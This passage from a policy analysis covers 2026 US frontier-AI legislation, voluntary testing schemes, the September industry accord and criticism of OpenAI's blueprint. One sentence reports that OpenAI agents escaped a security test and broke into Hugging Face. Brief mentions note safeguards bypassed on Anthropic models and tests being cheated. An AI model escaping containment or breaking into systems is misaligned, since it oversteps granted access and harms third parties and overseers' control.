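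This is still some way from pre-release approval. A company could release a model without asking anyone, and the government would have to act quickly, on good evidence, to stop it. Under the bill, an alarming enough assessment could delay a launch, which the blueprint had left unclear. The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised interventions, but a future president who needed another way to deal with such a risk would have to ask Congress for it.

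Companies that ignored an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and those that broke the transparency or verification rules up to $1 million. The lower fine would be less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's daily revenue, so a company under competitive pressure might pay it for a while. State attorneys general could choose to enforce these duties alongside the federal government, which would help if an administration friendly to the industry did nothing.

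The July bill would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its stated targets are the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's rule on training data would apparently survive. But Trahan's summary no longer mentions an expiry date or the protection for whistleblowers. If the preemption were permanent, a state that found the federal audits too weak could do little except lobby Congress. Some federal duties would be stricter than in the June draft. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary.

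Obernolte's separate, smaller bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law had made more formal progress. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, but companies would still choose whether to sign the agreements under which it tests their models.

### Testing without a law

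The White House changed course while the House was drafting legislation. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp break from putting rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* pointed out that only Congress could fund the testing body the order relied on.

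Mills also reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that month to require export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, because researchers had found ways around the models' safety guardrails. LawAI reasonably concluded that the government evidently did want to restrain some models and, without a suitable statute, was doing so by means that were neither transparent nor designed for the purpose.

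The voluntary scheme did not become much more transparent. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to review a framework for vetting frontier models. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. There may be good security reasons to hide some test methods, since a published test is easier to cheat, but they don't obviously justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens when one fails. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that they had not seen the rules when the largest companies had.

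### The Senate talks

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack gave legislators a concrete example. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and have a committee take it up in September.

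By then, however, the most likely route to a law was through the Senate, where Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters obtained from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be.

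On paper, these terms were tougher on the companies than the FRONTIER Act, but the main objection was that the talks would let the industry police itself. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) attributes this fear to Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups, and reports that OpenAI remained the most supportive. The disagreement was about who would run the safety tests. A power to block unsafe models would do little if officials had to rely on the developer's own results to identify them. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The critics' fear was reasonable, though nobody outside the talks could check it against a draft.

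| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate talks (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors or negotiators | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune |
| Main duties for developers | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, private verification, whistleblower protection | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and verification, by tier | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks; testing rules in dispute |
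| Power to stop a model | Injunctions against companies that break the rules | Temporary emergency orders | Power to block a release, strength undecided |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws, scope unpublished |
| Status in early December | Frontier rules carried into the FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not law | No law |

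Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the committee might take up a bill that month. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the Senate bill the most likely to lead to action in 2026, but expected it to face difficulty because the negotiators could not agree how far to go.

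The House leadership applied little pressure. When asked about regulation on CNN on 13 September, Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. Legislators need technical help from developers, but the Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so treating the companies as partners gives them a say in whether the House votes on regulating them.

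Three days later ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked for something firmer. In their letter, quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, they called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills that the House could take up immediately, so disagreement between the parties was not the only obstacle. Obernolte, the Republican who had done most of the drafting, was among the signers.

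### What Anthropic and Meta wanted

Anthropic prefers federal rules but has opposed preempting state laws before those rules exist. In June 2025, Amodei argued in The New York Times against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He called for a national transparency standard requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for serious risks, and accepted that it could then replace state laws. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three months later, it said it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on rules.

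On liability, Anthropic's position has been more favourable to developers. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, the company asked legislators to drop penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. It wanted them to rely instead on holding companies liable after a catastrophe, with courts allowed to consider the quality of a company's safety plan. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the proposal would have rewarded what it was already doing. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a weak safeguard against the worst cases because a disaster could cost far more than any company could pay.

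These positions help explain Anthropic's suspicion of the Senate talks. A bill that overrode state laws while leaving companies to test themselves would have been roughly what Amodei had argued against in 2025. It would also have denied Anthropic the advantage that strict safety rules give it over rivals, so the company had both principled and commercial reasons to be wary.

Meta has objected more to liability and to differences between state laws. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when it was releasing its main models for anyone to download. It argued that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with such models, and that separate state rules would fragment regulation. The first argument has some merit, since a developer cannot supervise a model running on someone else's computer, but that could equally be a reason for more caution about releasing dangerous models this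 way. In September 2025, a Meta spokesman described the milder SB 53 as a step towards balanced regulation. That month Meta also complained about a growing patchwork of inconsistent state rules as it launched a political committee for state elections.

In 2026 both companies accepted testing on terms they had helped discuss, and both took part in the unpublished August framework. At the White House in September, Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls and stressed that the technology needs public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. His remarks concerned voluntary commitments, which a company can support while opposing a law that would enforce them.

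### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under its main terms, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, presumably a response to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

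Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law doesn't penalize breaking a moral obligation, and none of the reported terms gave the public a right to see the audits. He planned to appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord, and a supervisor chosen after consulting the industry. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to report one another's failures, but they also share a motive to keep the standard low, and every signatory had something to hide from the others.

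Critics of the Senate talks had warned that the industry might end up policing itself, and the president was now recommending that it do so. The accord included the caveat that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." President Biden had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies in 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and three years later Congress had not turned those into law. Johnson attended the meeting. It is impossible to know whether the accord weakened the case for legislation in his mind, but it gave legislators who wanted to wait a respectable reason to do so.

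Amodei sounded less satisfied than Trump. He said that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion".

### After the midterms

Democrats responded with a plan for binding rules. On 7 October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law on frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The federal government would have a role in the testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Principles are much easier to write than a bill, and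 Cantwell was then in the minority.

In November her party won both chambers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question groups AI safety with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water use, so it is a poor measure of support for audits or emergency orders. The polls still made AI an issue that ambitious Democrats wanted to lead on.

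It soon became part of a leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer of New York to lead the new Senate majority. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan on the first day of the session, covering third-party evaluation, cyber and biological risks, and rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported the next day that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress; they had evidently stopped expecting much from the current one.

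Van Hollen replied within days. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), his plan would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks their products create. He would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate and create a joint committee on AI with members from both parties. The plan also covers the cost of data centres, export controls and oversight of how the industry finances itself. Liability is the most significant addition for the companies, because the FRONTIER Act would leave existing liability law largely unchanged.

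When Schumer was majority leader in 2023, he conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private sessions, the first of which included Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead a research group on AI policy, objected to the sessions at the time and urged the next leader not to repeat them. Executives may speak more frankly in private, but the public then cannot tell which of their requests later appeared in a bill.

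From January, Democrats can also call witnesses and demand documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that legislators have promised, including those into ties between the White House and the industry. The first target is likely to be Nvidia, the chipmaker. The Associated Press reported on 4 December 2026, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, that the party also intended to take on AI's most serious dangers. An investigation could reveal how officials negotiated the August framework without any new law.

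Passing a law will be harder. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

Preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in exchange. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a law along Cantwell's lines could help consumers and industry only if it replaced the "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork of state rules. Democrats have more leverage than they had in April, and could demand government testing or an expiry date in return. If the companies dislike the terms, they can wait and continue under a voluntary accord and a handful of state laws they already know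 how to follow.

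## What did supporters and critics say about the blueprint?

OpenAI drew more criticism than its ideas did. Some of the people with the least trust in the company liked its proposals for audits or a public wealth fund, while some who hated the proposals had little interest in the company. One way to sort the objections is to ask whether each would still apply if a university had published the same 13 pages. If so, the objection is about the proposals, and Congress would face it whoever wrote the bill. Otherwise it is about OpenAI, which could answer it only by changing its own behaviour.

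### The case for taking it seriously

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, made the fullest case for the blueprint. He thinks the companies stepped in because Congress and the Democratic Party left the big questions about AI and society unanswered. He argues in Noema that economic growth is becoming less tied to jobs and wages. As machines produce more of what people buy, the income goes to the machines' owners, and the richest tenth of Americans already own 93 per cent of all shares. If he is right, retraining workers will not be enough, and governments will have to spread ownership more widely. He therefore focuses mostly on the wealth fund.

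Some people suspect OpenAI of serving itself, but Gardels argues that a company can still take a position worth supporting. He thinks Anthropic did so when it resisted the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The comparison is generous to OpenAI, because publishing ideas carries very little risk, whereas Anthropic risked losing business by refusing a government customer.

He also points out that Altman has been more specific elsewhere. Altman once proposed that companies above a certain valuation pay 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares, into a public fund every year. At its spring valuation, OpenAI would have owed about $21 billion in the first year. The blueprint gives no rate, and Altman's earlier proposal makes it unlikely that this was for lack of ideas.

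In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, praises the blueprint's "solid foundation of redistributive ideas" and advises legislators to hold OpenAI to them rather than trust the company. For example, a senator who wants to tax AI profits could quote OpenAI in support, and the company would then have to back the bill or explain why it had changed its mind.

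OpenAI promised little. Searchlight claims that the company is now on record supporting something like the national electricity grid fund that one of the institute's fellows had proposed. But saying that data centres should pay their own way on energy is not the same as agreeing to pay into a fund, and OpenAI's lobbyists would surely notice the difference.

### Objections that any author would have faced

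Soribel Feliz advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, when it held nine forums on the subject. She told Goldman that she had most of the blueprint's contents in her handwritten notes from those sessions. Feliz gave OpenAI credit for putting the ideas on paper and did not think they were wrong. She objected that naming solutions is the easy part, and that OpenAI had done little to design the mechanisms that would make them work.

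It was fair to point out that the ideas were old, because Allen and VandeHei had introduced the paper in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal* as something no tech titan had ever done. But an idea's age can also be an advantage. Nick Vincent, who researches how people might use their data as leverage over AI companies, welcomed the paper on the day it came out and observed in *"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other* (2026) that many of the proposals have past policy work and even some evidence behind them. A government that wanted a wealth fund, for example, could start by studying Alaska's.

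Will Manidis, a technologist who describes himself as unabashedly pro-AI, drew a harsher conclusion from the same history. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that Congress has already considered and rejected most of these ideas. The 32-hour week has never reached a floor vote, and legislators have introduced a wealth tax four times without getting a committee vote. Manidis exaggerates when he writes that every proposal matches an existing bill, since he admits that the tax on automated labour has no bill number. His stronger complaint is that OpenAI proposed something close to Bernie Sanders's programme to a Republican Congress without naming a committee that might take up the wealth fund or a route by which it might pass.

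Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), published four days after the launch, also warned that the plans of Altman, Amodei and other executives might prove unrealistic, because Congress had a record of stalling on technology policy, from privacy to social media.

OpenAI had anticipated such complaints by calling the ideas "a starting point for discussion". Altman made a similar point in a video interview, Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, saying he expected other people to find better solutions. This is a reasonable defence of an early draft, but it is also convenient, because OpenAI can answer criticism of any particular idea by saying it was only exploratory. A university would have faced the same complaint about missing mechanisms, though probably in a milder form, because people don't expect a university to win the votes needed to pass its ideas.

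In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns against regulation, Crews (2026) objects to "the entanglement of business and government". He argues that when a state subsidises AI laboratories, owns shares in AI companies and helps to write their standards, it has reasons to protect the firms it already works with. He adds that the money tends to reach a few dominant companies while smaller ones struggle with the paperwork, and that a later administration could use the same arrangements to impose its politics on AI systems. He does welcome OpenAI's call for clear rules on how governments may use AI.

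Crews also objects to entanglement in AI plans from the White House and Congress, so his worry does not depend on who wrote the paper. It is a serious objection to the grid subsidies and the wealth fund. He is less convincing on the safety net, where he doubts that temporary programmes ever end. Searchlight describes Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, as "now-defunct", and Manidis mentions a broadband subsidy that expired and left 23 million households without support. Crews would rather rely on private insurance and contracts to contain the risks of AI, but a catastrophe might cause losses far larger than insurers could pay.

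Nicastro (2026) was friendlier in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason. He praised portable benefits, help with the paperwork of starting a business, and OpenAI's preference for building more energy infrastructure over banning new data centres. Crews was suspicious even of the portable benefits, which he expected to bring more administration.

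Nicastro rejected the higher taxes, citing Cato Institute research that associates higher corporate tax rates with less spending on research and fewer patents. That is a real drawback, and its size would depend on the tax rates, which OpenAI didn't specify. He also thought the government was unfit to run a wealth fund because state and local pension plans have accumulated $1.48 trillion in debt. The comparison is weak because a pension plan owes its members fixed benefits even when its investments do badly. A fund that paid out only its returns might disappoint people, but it wouldn't build up the same kind of debt.

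Nicastro also quotes Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who wanted the government to rethink its safety-net programmes instead of adding AI to them and hoping their flaws would disappear. Frazier's institute received grant money from OpenAI in August.

Searchlight thought the safety net was too narrow. OpenAI had suggested temporary help for workers in industries that AI disrupts, which reminded the institute of Trade Adjustment Assistance's strict eligibility rules. It wanted Congress to expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. Officials would then not have to decide which job losses AI had caused, but taxpayers would have to support many more people.

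Trade unionists objected more to how the blueprint distributes power than to how it distributes money. In *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, written for the Irish union Fórsa, Callinan said many of the ideas were worth engaging with, but noted that the word "union" appears only once, in the passage on shorter working weeks. Workers would receive dividends and benefits without gaining the means to bargain over how employers use AI. Callinan, Manidis and Nemitz pointed out that the New Deal came about under pressure from organised workers, despite resistance from many employers. Nemitz contrasted OpenAI's trials of a 32-hour week with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements with unions.

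OpenAI proposed a formal way for workers to collaborate with management, but not collective bargaining. Manidis suspects that it feared losing business support if it called for white-collar workers to unionise. Under OpenAI's proposal, workers could complain about a new AI system, whereas a union with a contract can sometimes stop one. This is an objection to the proposals themselves, and a university that left out collective bargaining would have deserved the same criticism.

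Callinan also used the paper to criticize his own government. He wrote that Ireland's strategy for digital technology and AI contains 90 actions but no meaningful framework for giving workers a voice. He asked what excuse the government had if even an AI company saw the need for a new social contract. Gardels had hoped that politicians would respond in roughly this way.

Manidis and Crews, who agree on little else, both attacked the idea of moving displaced workers into childcare, eldercare and similar work. Crews mocked it as a "pedicure-and-backrub economy" that underrates what people can do. Manidis described a closed loop in which AI companies keep the profits and the government pays everyone else to look after one another, with no real economy underneath. Both underrate care work, because looking after a child or a sick parent is valuable whether a family or a government pays for it.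 But Manidis is right that government programmes would have to fund many of these jobs, so wages would depend on how much of the AI companies' gains the government managed to tax.

### Objections that depend on OpenAI

Lucia Velasco, the economist who called OpenAI "the most interested party", used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office. She told Goldman that the company would operate "with significant freedom" under constraints it had largely helped to define. She thought the paper deserved serious attention as an attempt to set an agenda, but worried that the company that started the conversation might also decide how it ends.

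The objection would not apply if a university had written the blueprint. Since OpenAI wrote it, a practical remedy is for other people to write the rules. The grants that OpenAI later gave to independent organisations may help a little, but OpenAI chose the recipients.

Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, coined the word "policymercial" for what he regards as marketing copy in the form of policy proposals. His best example is the idea of helping workers start companies that use AI for accounting, marketing and procurement. He found no stated role in it for federal or state government, and called it "a product pitch, not a policy".

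Nicastro had also singled out this idea for praise, and Frazier thought such support could be critical for new businesses. The idea would look much less like a sales pitch if its author had nothing to sell. Manidis's objection would still need an answer, since Manidis doubts that a paralegal who has lost her job to AI can use a small grant and a model contract to compete with companies that control billions of dollars' worth of computing.

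Salvaggio's objection that the wealth fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success would also apply if someone else had written the blueprint. He criticises OpenAI for invoking underserved communities just before asking for more energy infrastructure, when those communities are often the most directly harmed by data centres.

His accusation that OpenAI is handing its safety research to the government is less convincing. OpenAI's call for public safety institutions was awkward after it had dissolved its own safety team. But a public body would probably examine OpenAI's models more sceptically than an OpenAI team would, so people who distrust the company have a good reason to want one.

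Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was the harshest of Goldman's critics. He argued that changes on this scale would take great political effort and will not happen by themselves, so the paper amounts to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI could look constructive while remaining unregulated. Callinan argued that this could happen because a wealth fund is much harder to enact than sensible safety standards, and the longer politicians spend on it, the longer AI companies operate without constraint.

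The charge that the blueprint is a distraction seems overstated. In early June, members of the House released a detailed draft on AI safety in the same week that the wealth fund was in the news. The blueprint also contains modest ideas, such as incident reporting, that do not depend on a new social contract.

Leicht's doubts about OpenAI's effort are harder to dismiss. He suggested the industry redirect its political money and lobbying skill towards the agenda it had published. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did not specify in an interview which legislation the company might support to turn the paper into policy, according to a press report excerpted in the Economic Security Project's *In the Media*. Teri Olle, an advocate who works with the project, said in the same report that she had not so far seen OpenAI contribute to the kinds of policies it was suggesting.

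Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was more positive. He told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents, and approved of its ideas on audits, incident reporting and limits on how governments use AI. He hoped that OpenAI would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing", a reference to Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. OpenAI has the formal defence that its president's donations are not the company's, but this is not very satisfying when he was the network's biggest donor.

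Calvin was not neutral about OpenAI. The company had implied that Elon Musk was secretly funding Encode, and Calvin had accused it of intimidating its critics. If anything, this makes his praise for the proposals more credible. He objects only to OpenAI's conduct, so his objection would not apply to a university making the same proposals, and OpenAI's leaders could remove it fairly easily by supporting the politicians they agree with.

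Manidis writes that OpenAI could also put its own shares into the wealth fund, commit to paying higher taxes, accept separate electricity rates for its data centres, and restore the old caps on investors' profits, all without waiting for Congress. He offers this as advice to an industry he wants to succeed. He writes that the railway companies that survived the populist anger of the late nineteenth century were those that accepted regulated prices before the government imposed something worse.

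His account of the history is selective, and he cannot know how much public goodwill a voluntary payment would earn. The demand is still reasonable, because OpenAI, unlike a university, owned shares it could have contributed when it recommended that the public own part of the AI industry.

### When the wealth fund found other sponsors

In June, two much more powerful sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, backed versions of the wealth fund. This was close to a test of what people thought of the idea when it did not come from OpenAI, although the versions differed a good deal.

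Soon after Sanders announced his plan for a 50 per cent public stake in AI companies, Altman asked to see him. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he also wanted the public to own shares in these companies and offered to promote the general idea with Sanders, but said he could not support 50 per cent. Sanders wanted a stake large enough to give the public a say in decisions, and he complained about the industry's election spending. Sanders's spokesman said afterwards that Altman had committed to none of the senator's main points. That Friday, Trump told reporters he too was interested in a "partnership" between AI companies and the public.

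*Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Altman first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. More recent talks centred on companies giving shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund dividends for every household.

This news makes it harder to dismiss the blueprint's wealth fund as publicity, since Altman had pursued the idea in private. But when OpenAI presented the fund as an exploratory idea in April, it didn't give readers the useful information that Altman had already taken a version of it to the president.

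Supporters in the industry were discussing government stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). Fortune (2026) raised the concern that taxpayers might end up making a giant investment in unprofitable companies just before they went public. That would be a bad bargain if the government bought the shares, but much less of a problem if the companies gave them away, as in the talks that NOTUS described.

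Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported several senators' views on government stakes in AI companies. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, supported them. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one company only to find that a competitor had the better product. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, was open to discussion but worried that the government would favour companies it partly owned when awarding contracts. Josh Hawley did not want "big government owning Big Tech", though he was more favourable to a sovereign wealth fund.

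Angus King, an independent from Maine, said a government that owned part of a company would have a "built-in conflict of interest" when it considered a rule that might reduce the company's profits.

None of these objections depends on OpenAI. Rounds's is the easiest to answer, because a fund could hold shares in many companies, as the blueprint suggests. King's is harder. Werd I/O, a technology blog, notes that the Trump administration began supporting the chipmaker Intel after taking a 10 per cent stake. But it also points out that the British government taxes fossil fuels and has still promoted electric cars, and that governments that collect tobacco taxes still restrict smoking. The conflict also depends on the size of the stake. Few voters would oppose a safety rule to protect the $5 a year that a 5 per cent holding in OpenAI might pay them. A 50 per cent stake would tempt them much more,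 although it would also give the public votes it could use to control the company.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed public ownership for reasons similar to Crews's. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" in which the state could use AI to watch citizens and reward approved behaviour. He also blamed Altman and Amodei for the popularity of Sanders's bill, because they had predicted enormous job losses and then begun to back away from that prediction. He wrote that he could "almost support" the bill as a tax on stupidity.

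The left was also divided. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defended public ownership. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shared Sanders's goals of democratic control of AI companies and a public share of their wealth, but favoured a different way of reaching them.

Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Semafor that giving equity to the government was not how her members had imagined a fairer economy. She was responding to Trump's version of the idea and plainly distrusted him. But she also agreed with the interviewer that how companies make their money matters more than the returns, which is close to Callinan's complaint about the blueprint. She planned to focus on state laws and elections.

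Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, produced its own plan on 10 June. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, far more than OpenAI later gave in grants. Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

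Anthropic also supplied some of the thresholds that OpenAI had left out. It recommended different government responses for unemployment rates of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate at the time was 4.3 per cent. These thresholds are more useful than none, but any trigger based on the unemployment rate can miss job losses caused by AI. In the invented state whose employers replaced 30,000 workers with AI, the rate reached only 4.8 per cent, still below Anthropic's first threshold.

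Anthropic wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compared this to aviation, where regulators do not let unsafe aircraft fly. The proposal went well beyond OpenAI's audits, which gave nobody the power to stop a release. Crews cites federal control of airspace as a case of regulation that made an industry rigid. But Velasco's warning about interested parties also applies to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

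## Does OpenAI's record match what the blueprint asks for?

OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 mostly does not match the blueprint. The company opposed a California bill that would have required audits of frontier models, then asked the federal government to override state safety laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation from companies. Its record since May 2026 is a closer match. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that requires audits, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. But it has not accepted that the government should decide which models a company may release.

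A company can support an idea and oppose a bill that contains it without being hypocritical, because bills contain other things too. Salvaggio accuses OpenAI of helping to kill its own proposals in California, but allows that the company may have objected to state regulation, or to the details, more than to the goals. The table pairs ideas from OpenAI's list of 20 with bills that contain something similar.

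| Blueprint's proposal | Bill with a similar provision | OpenAI's first position on the bill | Its position since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the most capable models | SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Opposed it | Backs audits in Illinois's SB 315, now law, and in a Massachusetts bill |
| Incident reporting | SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Wanted an exemption for companies that follow federal or international rules | Supports the law and wants it to cover models still in training |
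| Incident reporting | RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Praised it once it had passed | Supports the law |
| Auditing standards and a network of auditors | SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | No formal endorsement before September 2026 | Endorsed both on 9 September |
| Tools against biological misuse | AB 1864, California, 2026, on screening orders for synthetic DNA | No formal endorsement before September 2026 | Endorsed it on 9 September |
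| Right to AI | SB 1047, which included a public computing cluster | Opposed the bill as a whole | Supports SB 53, which revived the plan for a cluster |
| Public wealth fund | Senator Sanders's bill for a 50 per cent public stake, 2026 | None, as the bill is newer than the blueprint | Altman likes public ownership but rejects 50 per cent |

Nearly all of OpenAI's action on the blueprint has been on safety. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) promised to work with policymakers on portable benefits, taxes, wealth funds and safety nets, but it named no bill for any of them. It was more definite about electricity, supporting a requirement that state regulators set special tariffs to make data centres pay the extra costs they create. It also supports disclosure of data centres' water and electricity use, with exceptions for trade secrets. These positions partly answer two of the blueprint's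 critics. Manidis had asked for separate electricity rates, and Nemitz had complained that OpenAI did not ask for mandatory disclosure.

### From licensing to preemption

Altman once asked for much more than the blueprint does. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. The blueprint, published three years later, includes the audits but not the licensing agency.

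OpenAI was meanwhile asking the European Union for lighter rules. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which Time magazine made public in June 2023, it argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to risky uses. The label mattered because the draft AI Act reserved its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The final law did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gave their developers a separate set of duties. Regulating how people use a model is reasonable, since the same software can write poems or screen job applicants, but this approach is in tension with a call for licensing, which regulates the model regardless of its use.

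OpenAI's sharpest conflict with the blueprint was its opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports, safety protocols before deployment and protection for whistleblowers, according to Salvaggio. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon wanted the federal government to handle the risks the bill addressed. OpenAI also argued that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to Nemitz's essay for Tech Policy Press.

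According to Longterm Wiki, Wiener answered both points. He said the bill covered every company that did business in California, so a company that moved its head office to Texas would still have to comply, and that California had passed a data privacy law without waiting for Congress. He described the bill as asking laboratories to formalise safety tests they had already promised to carry out, and noted that OpenAI's letter had not criticised any of its provisions. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

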